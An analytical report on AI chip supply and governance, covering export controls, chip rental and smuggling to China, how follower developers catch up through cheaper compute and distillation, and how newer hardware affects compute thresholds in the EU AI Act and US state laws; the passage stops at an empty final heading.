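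The models' parameters provide better evidence about training. A developer starts training by filling a model with random numbers. A GPU generates these in parallel on its cores, so the pattern depends on how many cores the chip has. Training doesn't completely erase this pattern. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes how researchers regenerated the starting numbers for different chips and checked which set matched the published model.

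| Model | Developer | Chip that matches |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | Blackwell B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Blackwell GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | Blackwell GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | Blackwell B200 or B300 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | Blackwell GB200 or GB300 |

The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026). The researchers also reproduced the match for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 on real Blackwells. But the test identifies only the chip that generated a model's starting numbers, and a developer could in principle have generated them on one machine and trained on another. The researchers acknowledge this, and they don't claim to know where the chips were or whether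 anyone broke the law, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). None of the matches involves a GLM model or Xiaomi's MiMo models.

Unemployment Labs also estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months, with hardware costing roughly $200 million to $300 million for some clusters. At $70,000 a chip, that would buy about 3,000 to 4,300 chips. Four thousand GB200s running for 75 days at 40% utilisation would perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 16-bit precision, slightly more than GPT-4's training compute and about a twentieth of Grok 4's. This total is only a rough guide because the researchers are not confident in their chip counts.

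Press reports suggest that Zhipu and Moonshot AI depended on foreign computing too. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new rules could delay it until early 2027 or later, Reuters reported. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for data-centre capacity in Indonesia, according to The Information. Both reports appear in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

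### Renting abroad and smuggling

Until November, Chinese companies could apparently rent chips they couldn't buy. BIS had advised that selling computing time was outside its rules because the seller ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand therefore bought Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese companies. The Korea Times reports that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor.

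BIS now says its October 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That exposes operators to penalties for deals that looked legal when they signed them. A court might reject BIS's claim, though, because it conflicts with the agency's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this power.

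Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Nvidia's distributors have reportedly told customers that they won't sell to companies that rent any amount of computing power to Chinese businesses.

American investigators broke up a smuggling ring in Texas that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. Prosecutors have also charged three people linked to a Californian company with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers. The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that US authorities suspect of passing chips to Chinese buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over his affair with a former Megaspeed executive, then got his job back. He told the Senate on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia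 CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* (2026). In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

Restricted chips appear in public purchasing records. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, includes a contract for four A100s at a state-owned research institute. Orders that small show that restricted chips are available, but they are little help in estimating how many reach the big developers.

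Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China, with a median estimate of 660,000. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected or how many missing chips ended up in China. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would have come from smuggled chips.

The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips make up 22% of China's computing resources and overseas rental 24%. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's compute by more than 60%. The 24% figure implies that rental adds about a third to China's other compute, so the two estimates differ by a factor of nearly two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claims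 only that its total is accurate to within a factor of ten.

Older Nvidia chips were evidently not scarce in China in September 2024, when the Financial Times reported that small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server of eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States. The comparison predates both Blackwell and the 2026 shortage, so it doesn't show what a Chinese developer now pays for a newer chip.

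Chinese users seem to have got their hardware overseas at ordinary prices. The Wall Street Journal reported that 36,000 Blackwell chips installed in Malaysia for ByteDance would cost more than $2.5 billion, or about $70,000 each, close to the advertised price of a B300 elsewhere. Losing access to these data centres could therefore raise Chinese developers' costs as well as reduce their supply of chips.

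### Do the controls hold China back?

Supporters of the controls point to the compute gap. Huawei produces a few per cent of what Nvidia does, its chips are several years behind, and SMIC's factories keep it from improving as fast as Nvidia. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, also said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

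The immediate loss may be modest. If Chinese developers lost all their overseas capacity and their largest runs shrank by the same 24%, they would be set back about two months, since frontier training runs grow fivefold a year. But the loss could be larger, because the chips they rented abroad included many of their newest, and a connected cluster of Blackwells is harder to replace than scattered older chips with the same total speed. GLM-5.5's reported delay of a month or more is consistent with either a modest or a larger loss.

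Opponents argue that the controls create a captive market for Huawei. Huang and his allies have long made this case, and the White House accepted it when it allowed H200 sales, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. Huawei's AI chip revenue is growing by about 60% a year, and its customers now include companies that used to buy from Nvidia. If Chinese engineers write their training code for Huawei's Ascend chips, they will have less reason to return to Nvidia's software.

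The H200 episode weakens that argument. When Washington allowed the sales, Beijing held the chips back to protect Chinese makers, so Huawei would have gained customers with or without the American ban. Huawei's factories can also barely keep up with orders this year, so a lack of demand isn't limiting it. Extra revenue could help it build more capacity later, but the controls on chipmaking machines and memory slow that down. Washington could keep those controls even if it allowed sales of finished chips.

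A second argument against the controls is that scarcity makes Chinese developers better at saving compute. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan listed limited access to compute and capital among the reasons for China's focus on efficient models. DeepSeek's V3, which uses 8-bit arithmetic and limits traffic between its servers, is an example of what engineers can do under such constraints. But American developers can copy published methods and run them on more chips. The Blackwell traces also suggest that Chinese developers' progress in 2026 came partly from better hardware, so it doesn't clearly show what they can do without it.

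The two sides are partly arguing about different periods. In every estimate here, China has far less domestic computing power than the United States through 2028, so the controls should limit how many Chinese companies can train large models. By the 2030s, Chinese memory and chip factories may have grown enough to change this, and nobody can confidently say how much of that growth the controls will have caused.

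### Everyone else

For most other countries, the November rule removed the prospect of a worldwide licensing system by formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. Countries in three groups that BIS watches closely, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, still need licences for advanced chips.

Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because BIS considers the risk of diversion to China high there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft can therefore bring Rubin chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, and a local developer may rent from an American cloud because the local one is waiting for a licence. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's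 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Data-centre owners who bought chips to serve Chinese customers now need new tenants. The owners may find them quickly in a year when even large developers couldn't get enough chips. Some of the capacity could go to developers in Southeast Asia, India or Europe, but American AI companies will also bid for it and can pay more.

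## Do better chips let more developers reach the frontier?

A developer that can't outbid American AI companies for chips still gains something every year. The same money buys more computation, and better training methods get more out of each operation. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two gains in one formula:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

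The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance, such as accuracy in predicting text, and improves as algorithms improve.

When either function improves, any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But a fixed budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect, and the developer with the biggest budget gets the best model. If this is right, better chips let more developers match past frontier models but not current ones, because the richest developers keep reaching new capabilities first.

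### Where the argument can fail

Pilz and colleagues start with three simplifying assumptions, including that every developer's spending stays constant, and then relax each one. AI companies' investment actually rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies, and the record cost of a training run has roughly doubled each year since GPT-4. This growth in spending increases the leaders' advantage.

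Another assumption, that everyone gets the same chips and methods, does not hold because the largest buyers get new chips first, Google pays much less for TPUs than its customers do, and leading developers publish little about their methods. The leaders may also use their best models to speed up their own research, though Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that this was not yet making a decisive difference.

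Methods do spread from leading developers to others. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But leading developers can copy their followers too, especially those that publish their models, so the spread of methods doesn't clearly favour poorer developers.

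The least realistic assumption is that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. They can also pay for access to a stronger model, download an open-weight one, or train their own on a stronger model's answers. These shortcuts mostly help developers with few chips.

The leaders' advantage also matters less once extra performance stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more achieves almost nothing. Some office work may be close to a similar point. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. In trading or law, where the aim is to beat an opponent, even a small lead stays valuable.

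### Catching up on a fiftieth of the budget

Suppose a developer can spend only a fiftieth of what a frontier run costs. If its budget never grows, the time it needs to match that run is:

years = ln(50) ÷ ln(yearly improvement in what a dollar achieves)

At the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for chips, this takes 9.8 years. If algorithms also cut the compute needed to a third each year, a dollar achieves 4.47 times as much each year (1.49 × 3), and the time falls to 2.6 years. The next table also shows how much larger the biggest run would be by then if frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

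| Algorithmic progress per year | Years to match the run | Compute of the largest run by then (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9.8 | over 7 million |
| 3× | 2.6 | 67 |
| 16× | 1.2 | 7 |
| 60× | 0.9 | 4 |

The first row can't happen because nobody could build or pay for a run that large, so the growth rate will have to fall long before then. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, growing fourfold a year would require AI infrastructure spending to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

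The second row uses Grok 4, which would have cost about $515 million to train on H100s. A developer with $10 million could match it around the start of 2028. On these trends, the leaders would then be spending nearly 1,200 times that developer's budget on a run, up from 50 times at the start of the period. If the record cost only doubles each year, as published estimates suggest, the ratio would still reach about 300.

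Algorithmic progress accounts for most of the gain in this calculation. If chips improved by only 25% a year, as Matsuoka assumes, the wait would grow from 2.6 years to 3.0. Renters fared worse than that in 2026, when higher H100 rents meant the same budget bought about 40% less compute.

The picture is better for a developer whose budget grows as fast as the leaders'. Its compute grows fivefold a year and its algorithms improve threefold, a combined 15-fold, so its lag stays constant:

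lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(15)

A developer with a fiftieth of the leaders' compute would stay about 17 months behind, and one with a tenth would stay about 10 months behind. A developer would need at least a fifteenth of the leaders' compute to stay within a year of the frontier without copying.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Several estimates of algorithmic progress are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, and a study of prices gave about threefold.

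In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running models. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper chips. To remove those effects, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell for close to cost because any company can host them, and adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year. This agrees with the training estimates but supports them only weakly, because a method can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

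*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts many benchmarks on one scale and reports somewhat faster progress than earlier work, though the results are broadly consistent.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with the least training compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year under one averaging method and 60-fold under another. The post's forecast for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

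The two groups of estimates mostly measure different things. The threefold figure covers pretraining up to 2023. MIRI's figure includes post-training. It also includes the benefit a late developer gets from copying, because it counts only the compute used to train the later model and leaves out other developers' work that made the copying possible.

MIRI's figure is probably too high even as a measure of catching up. One reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that later developers are more likely to tune their models to the benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. The reader agreed, however, that threefold was too low.

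Two models in Epoch AI's data allow a rough check of the threefold annual rate of progress. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used about a sixth of its estimated training compute. Threefold annual progress would cut the compute requirement sevenfold in that time, so DeepSeek-V3 should have roughly matched GPT-4. It scored seven points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Mistral, a French developer, released Mixtral 8×22B 13 months after GPT-4 with about a ninth of its compute, by a speculative estimate. At the same rate of progress, that would be too little compute to match GPT-4, and the model scored five points lower.

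### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best public test of the access effect is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, or eight ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On a stricter test, which required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag was six months. The lag had averaged three months from 2023 to October 2025.

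Most other 2026 measurements of the lag fall between three and seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) used another index and found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model was well ahead, scoring 60 points to GLM-5.2's 51. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test and six to seven months in cybersecurity.

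The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't train for, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Even so, models half a year behind the frontier can now be both dangerous and useful. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's growth, whereas hardly anyone did paid work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025.

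The access effect is strong. GPT-4 led the field when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and by May 2026 at least eight other developers had models with higher ECI scores than GPT-4. The performance effect has also held up. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

### How much of catching up is copying?

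Followers have been catching up faster than their compute would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. The lag formula predicts a delay of nearly 11 months for that gap, but K2.5 came within two ECI points of GPT-5 in under six months. Moonshot's next model scored slightly higher than GPT-5 about three months later.

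Distillation could explain much of the difference. As the term is now loosely used, it means training a weaker model on a large number of answers written by a stronger one. Epoch AI guesses that this cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A threefold reduction would shorten the predicted delay for K2.5 to about six months, close to the actual delay.

The evidence for the size of the saving is limited. Epoch AI relies partly on Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other methods, so distillation alone saved at most a factor of six. Smaller models also learn less from distillation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%.

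Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. At the $25 to $30 per million tokens that Matsuoka gives for Anthropic's top models, 100 billion tokens would cost at most $3 million, or about 2% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

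Leading developers could make copying harder by keeping their best models private or selling them only to selected customers. Followers would still have to do their own reinforcement learning, because a model needs its own trial and error as well as good examples to learn to solve long problems. Distillation therefore shortens the lag but does not let a developer overtake the model it copies.

### A frontier run at forty times the price

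Matsuoka puts the cost of a frontier run in 2026 at $1.5 billion and the cost of near-frontier replication at $40 million, a ratio of about 40. By 2030 he expects replication to cost about $5 million and a frontier run to cost 3,600 to 7,400 times as much. He cites no source for either starting figure.

The ratio compares the cost of building a model from scratch ($1.5 billion) with the cost of reinforcement learning and distillation on top of an open-weight model that someone else trained ($40 million).

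DeepSeek-V4-Pro's complete training run used an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute and a seventh of GPT-5's. By the formula for the 29-day run, it would have cost around $10 million on owned H100s, or about $20 million on H100s rented at November's prices. The $40 million is therefore plausible for one run, even including the base model, but it is far too little for a whole research programme, since MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year.

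Matsuoka's forecast for 2030 is more doubtful. He predicts that the cost of replication will fall by 40% a year. That would be slow for a fixed goal, since threefold algorithmic progress and slightly cheaper chips would cut the cost by over 70% a year. But he defines the goal as the previous frontier, which moves up every year. If frontier compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as he assumes, the cost of staying one step behind should rise about as fast as the cost of the frontier.

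Replication can get cheaper only if other companies keep giving away better base models, and they may not. Meta was once the best-known supporter of open weights, but it released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights, and Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is also moving towards closed releases.

### Staff, data and revenue

Having more chips doesn't guarantee a better model. xAI is thought to have used nearly eight times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but GPT-5, released a month later, scored higher. Epoch AI considers Grok 4 inefficient for its size.

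The richest developers can pay the most for good researchers, who know which experiments to skip. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for living costs, the American salaries are about twice as high.

Data was also expected to become a limit. Pilz and colleagues cite a projection that developers could run out of high-quality text by 2026. Through distillation, followers can train on text generated by stronger models instead, but only while those models are available to them. Leaders also learn from how paying customers use their models, and followers can't download that data.

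Revenue funds everything else. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized sales grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year. In 2025, MiniMax and Zhipu together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic did.

Customers also pay far more for the best models. Matsuoka reports that in late May 2026 Anthropic earned about 42% of the revenue on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many companies' models, from 11% of the tokens. That is nearly six times as much per token as the other companies averaged. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, argues that closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up". It predicts that open models will stay closest in coding, where public code is plentiful and a computer can check the answers.

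### Who can train what

The table sorts developers by what they have shown they can do. The ECI scores date from May 2026, and most have a 90% range of about ten points.

| Group | Developers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can train at the frontier | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta | 1.0 to 1.7 million H100e each at the end of 2025; best ECI scores of 155 to 159 |
| Can follow within a year | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Alibaba | training runs mostly of 4 to 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP; best scores of about 150 to 152 for the last three; measured lags of four to seven months |
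| Can only adapt models | most universities, start-ups and public bodies | grants and budgets that seldom cover even one follower-sized run |

Meta's place in the first group is the least secure because it rests on a single model. SpaceXAI has the chips to belong there, and its Grok 4 run was the largest known, but it has since cut back its own projects. MiniMax probably belongs in the second group, given its budget. Mistral and Xiaomi are harder to classify. Epoch AI lists no compute figure for the Mistral Medium model of August 2025, and researchers have not matched Xiaomi's MiMo models to a particular chip.

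Better chips have done the most to open up the second group. Ten Rubin racks, running at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, could repeat Kimi K2.5's training run in about two months. Buying the racks would cost around $78 million, but a company could rent them for only those two months.

Some public machines are also large enough, and Isambard-AI could do the same run in a month. The Indian government's grant to Sarvam, 4,096 H100s for six months, would be enough for more than four such runs. If experiments took the same share of compute as they do at MiniMax, the grant would be just enough for one such model and the research behind it. At Zhipu's ratio, it would cover about half of that. A concentrated grant can therefore give one company enough compute to be a follower, but the company would still need engineers who had trained such a model before.

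Most people in the last group will never train a large model, but they still benefit from the access effect. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A university laboratory with a few H100s can adapt such a model to its own data, and each new open-weight release gives it a better starting point without a bigger budget.

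## What do new chips do to rules that count computation or track hardware?

The European Union, California and New York use training compute to decide which AI developers face extra safety duties. A developer can estimate its training compute before a run begins, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. But the thresholds are fixed numbers of operations, and each generation of chips makes them easier to reach.

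### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold, FLOP | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ (a guideline), for models that generate text, speech, images or video | document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training data | in force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect against theft | same dates |
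| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; developers with revenue over $500 million also publish a safety framework | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶, with revenue over $500 million | publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's strictest duties are for models as capable as the most advanced ones, and the law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is one of them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Because developers plan their compute in advance, this can mean before training starts, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*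 (2025). A developer can argue that its model isn't that capable, but it must supply the evidence and meet the duties until the Commission agrees. The Commission can also impose the duties on a model below the threshold.

Enforcement of the EU AI Act has only just begun. The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026 (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

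### Reaching 10²⁶ with fewer chips

At 40% utilisation, a developer needs about 32,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A chip that trains three times as fast cuts that to about 10,700. Rubin's advantage depends on the number format, so the table shows each format separately, also assuming 90 days and 40% utilisation.

| Chip and number format | Peak speed, PFLOPS | Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips for 10²⁵ FLOP |
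|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1 | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 | 8,000 | 800 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17.5 | 1,800 | 180 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35 | 920 | 90 |

One Rubin rack using 4-bit arithmetic could pass the EU's threshold in under four months. This is optimistic, because memory would probably keep utilisation below 40% and nobody has shown publicly that a months-long frontier run works in 4 bits. Two or three racks using 8-bit arithmetic would reach the threshold in 90 days.

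The threshold also gets cheaper to reach. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year, the hardware cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run halves about every 21 months. Renting became more expensive in 2026, but over a longer period companies with much less than $500 million in revenue will probably be able to afford such a run. Under California's revenue test, they would not have to publish a safety framework but would still have to report incidents.

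A fixed threshold can also miss models that matter, mostly because algorithms improve. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5, a far stronger model, is below it at 5.8 × 10²⁴. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 9.7 × 10²⁴, is so close to the threshold that outsiders can't tell which side the model is on.

### How many models will cross?

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030, with low and high scenarios for 2030 of about 60 and 500. It counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, so a regulator that counted each version separately would have more to check.

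Publicly known models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are well behind the number Epoch AI projected. Among the best-known estimates, only Grok-3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 exceed that level, and all three came out in the first seven months of 2025. Even the projection's low scenario had about 10 such models by the start of 2027.

Secrecy probably explains part of the shortfall, because the leading developers spend enough on compute that they could have crossed the threshold several times without outsiders knowing. But the projection also assumed that the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. GPT-5, which was trained with a speculatively estimated 6 to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, shows that a leading model doesn't always need a record run.

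Spending affects the projection more than chips do. Epoch AI tested how much each assumption changed the count and found that hardware efficiency had little effect. Its high and low guesses for hardware and run length differed by a factor of 3 to 10 in 2030, while its guesses for investment in the largest run differed by a factor of about 300.

The Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, and the law lists better hardware efficiency as one reason to do so. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) includes a review of the threshold. By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, even though tens of models were likely to pass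 the 10²⁵ threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). There is no public sign that it has acted since.

Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would give 36 evaluators a manageable list of models, but on current estimates it would exclude GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Leaving it at 10²⁵ would keep both covered, but would also bring in additional ordinary models each year. Each developer could request an exemption, which officials would have to assess. A threshold set as a share of the largest training run would keep up with the frontier, but regulators would first need to know how large that run was.

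### Does a 4-bit operation count as one FLOP?

The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, while American export rules weight a chip's operations by their number of bits.

Counting all operations equally, regardless of precision, makes more sense for a rule about models. Training a given model on a given text takes the same number of operations whether the numbers have 16 bits or 4. If the EU weighted operations by their bits, a developer could switch from 16 bits to 4 and cut its total by three-quarters, and the model might be just as capable. California's law counts "integer or floating-point operations" and doesn't mention precision, so equal counting is the most natural reading of it.

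Estimating compute from hardware is still a problem. The European Commission allows developers to calculate their compute from the number of chips and their peak speed. Its worked examples use 16-bit peak speeds, but it doesn't say which peak to use for a run in another format. At 40% utilisation, 8,000 Rubin chips running for 90 days would do 10²⁶ FLOP in 16 bits and almost nine times as much in 4 bits. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, but an inspector who knew only the number of chips and days couldn't get nearly that close.

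### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The EU threshold applies to cumulative compute, meaning all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The European Commission gives examples of what to include and exclude.

| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| computation that directly updates the parameters | testing that only measures the model |
| generating training data that isn't public, including discarded samples | generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
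| training another model whose parameters the developer merges in or starts from | training the "parent" model in distillation |
| | exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | training helper models, such as the reward models that score answers |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. The guidance on what to count doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name. Updating the parameters clearly counts, and the model's attempts at tasks probably do too, because they resemble private synthetic data and the model learns from them. California's law explicitly includes reinforcement learning in the total.

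Whether a rule counts the compute used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning can determine whether a model crosses its threshold. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and 10²⁴ for the updates in reinforcement learning. If generating the attempts takes four times as much compute as the updates, as it did for INTELLECT-2, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Without the attempts, it is 7 × 10²⁴. The newest hardware also makes this compute harder to count, because developers can generate attempts on inference chips that serve customers at other times. Someone then has to work out how much of each chip's time went to training.

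Leaving the parent model's compute out of the count helps developers that copy other models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would have taken about 4 × 10²² FLOP to generate if the model used 200 billion parameters per token. Even if that compute counted as synthetic data generation, it would add less than half a per cent of the EU threshold, while distillation may have cut the compute a follower needs several-fold.

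### Fewer racks, harder questions

Regulators can also track the chips themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is physical, measurable and hard to copy, and because a few companies make nearly all of it. Advanced AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips in 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

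Each unit of new hardware is easier to track, because a liquid-cooled rack can't be hidden in an office the way a server can. But a threshold-sized run needs far fewer units, so its site is much less conspicuous. Doing 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes 32,000 H100s drawing up to 40 megawatts, or about 26 Rubin racks drawing under 5 megawatts if they train in 8 bits.

Fixed limits on clusters go out of date in the same way. A US executive order in 2023 required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed took 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers, but would take only about 40 Rubin racks using 4-bit numbers. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

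Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal who is using them to train which models. Several companies share the chips at Colossus 2, for example, and the same racks can serve customers one week and train a model the next. Developers can also spread work over old chips or several sites. Pooled training makes this easier, but so far only for small models.

### Customer checks and chip registries

Cloud companies could check who is renting their chips, as banks and airlines already check their customers' identities. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* outlines a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before providing access to the chips. The board considers the approach technically feasible and would apply it only to large runs.

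The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report their large training runs, but the Biden administration left office without finalising the rule. The narrower export rule of November 2026 mainly makes operators find out whether their customers are Chinese-owned. Neither approach covers a developer that trains on its own chips, and a customer could split its order among several clouds without being noticed unless the cloud companies compared records.

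Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry that would record who holds AI chips. Nobody runs one yet. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose GPU imports would be a small national version. New racks would be the easiest to register, since a few makers ship them to known buyers, and chips that owners have already resold or smuggled would be the hardest.

### Chips that report on themselves

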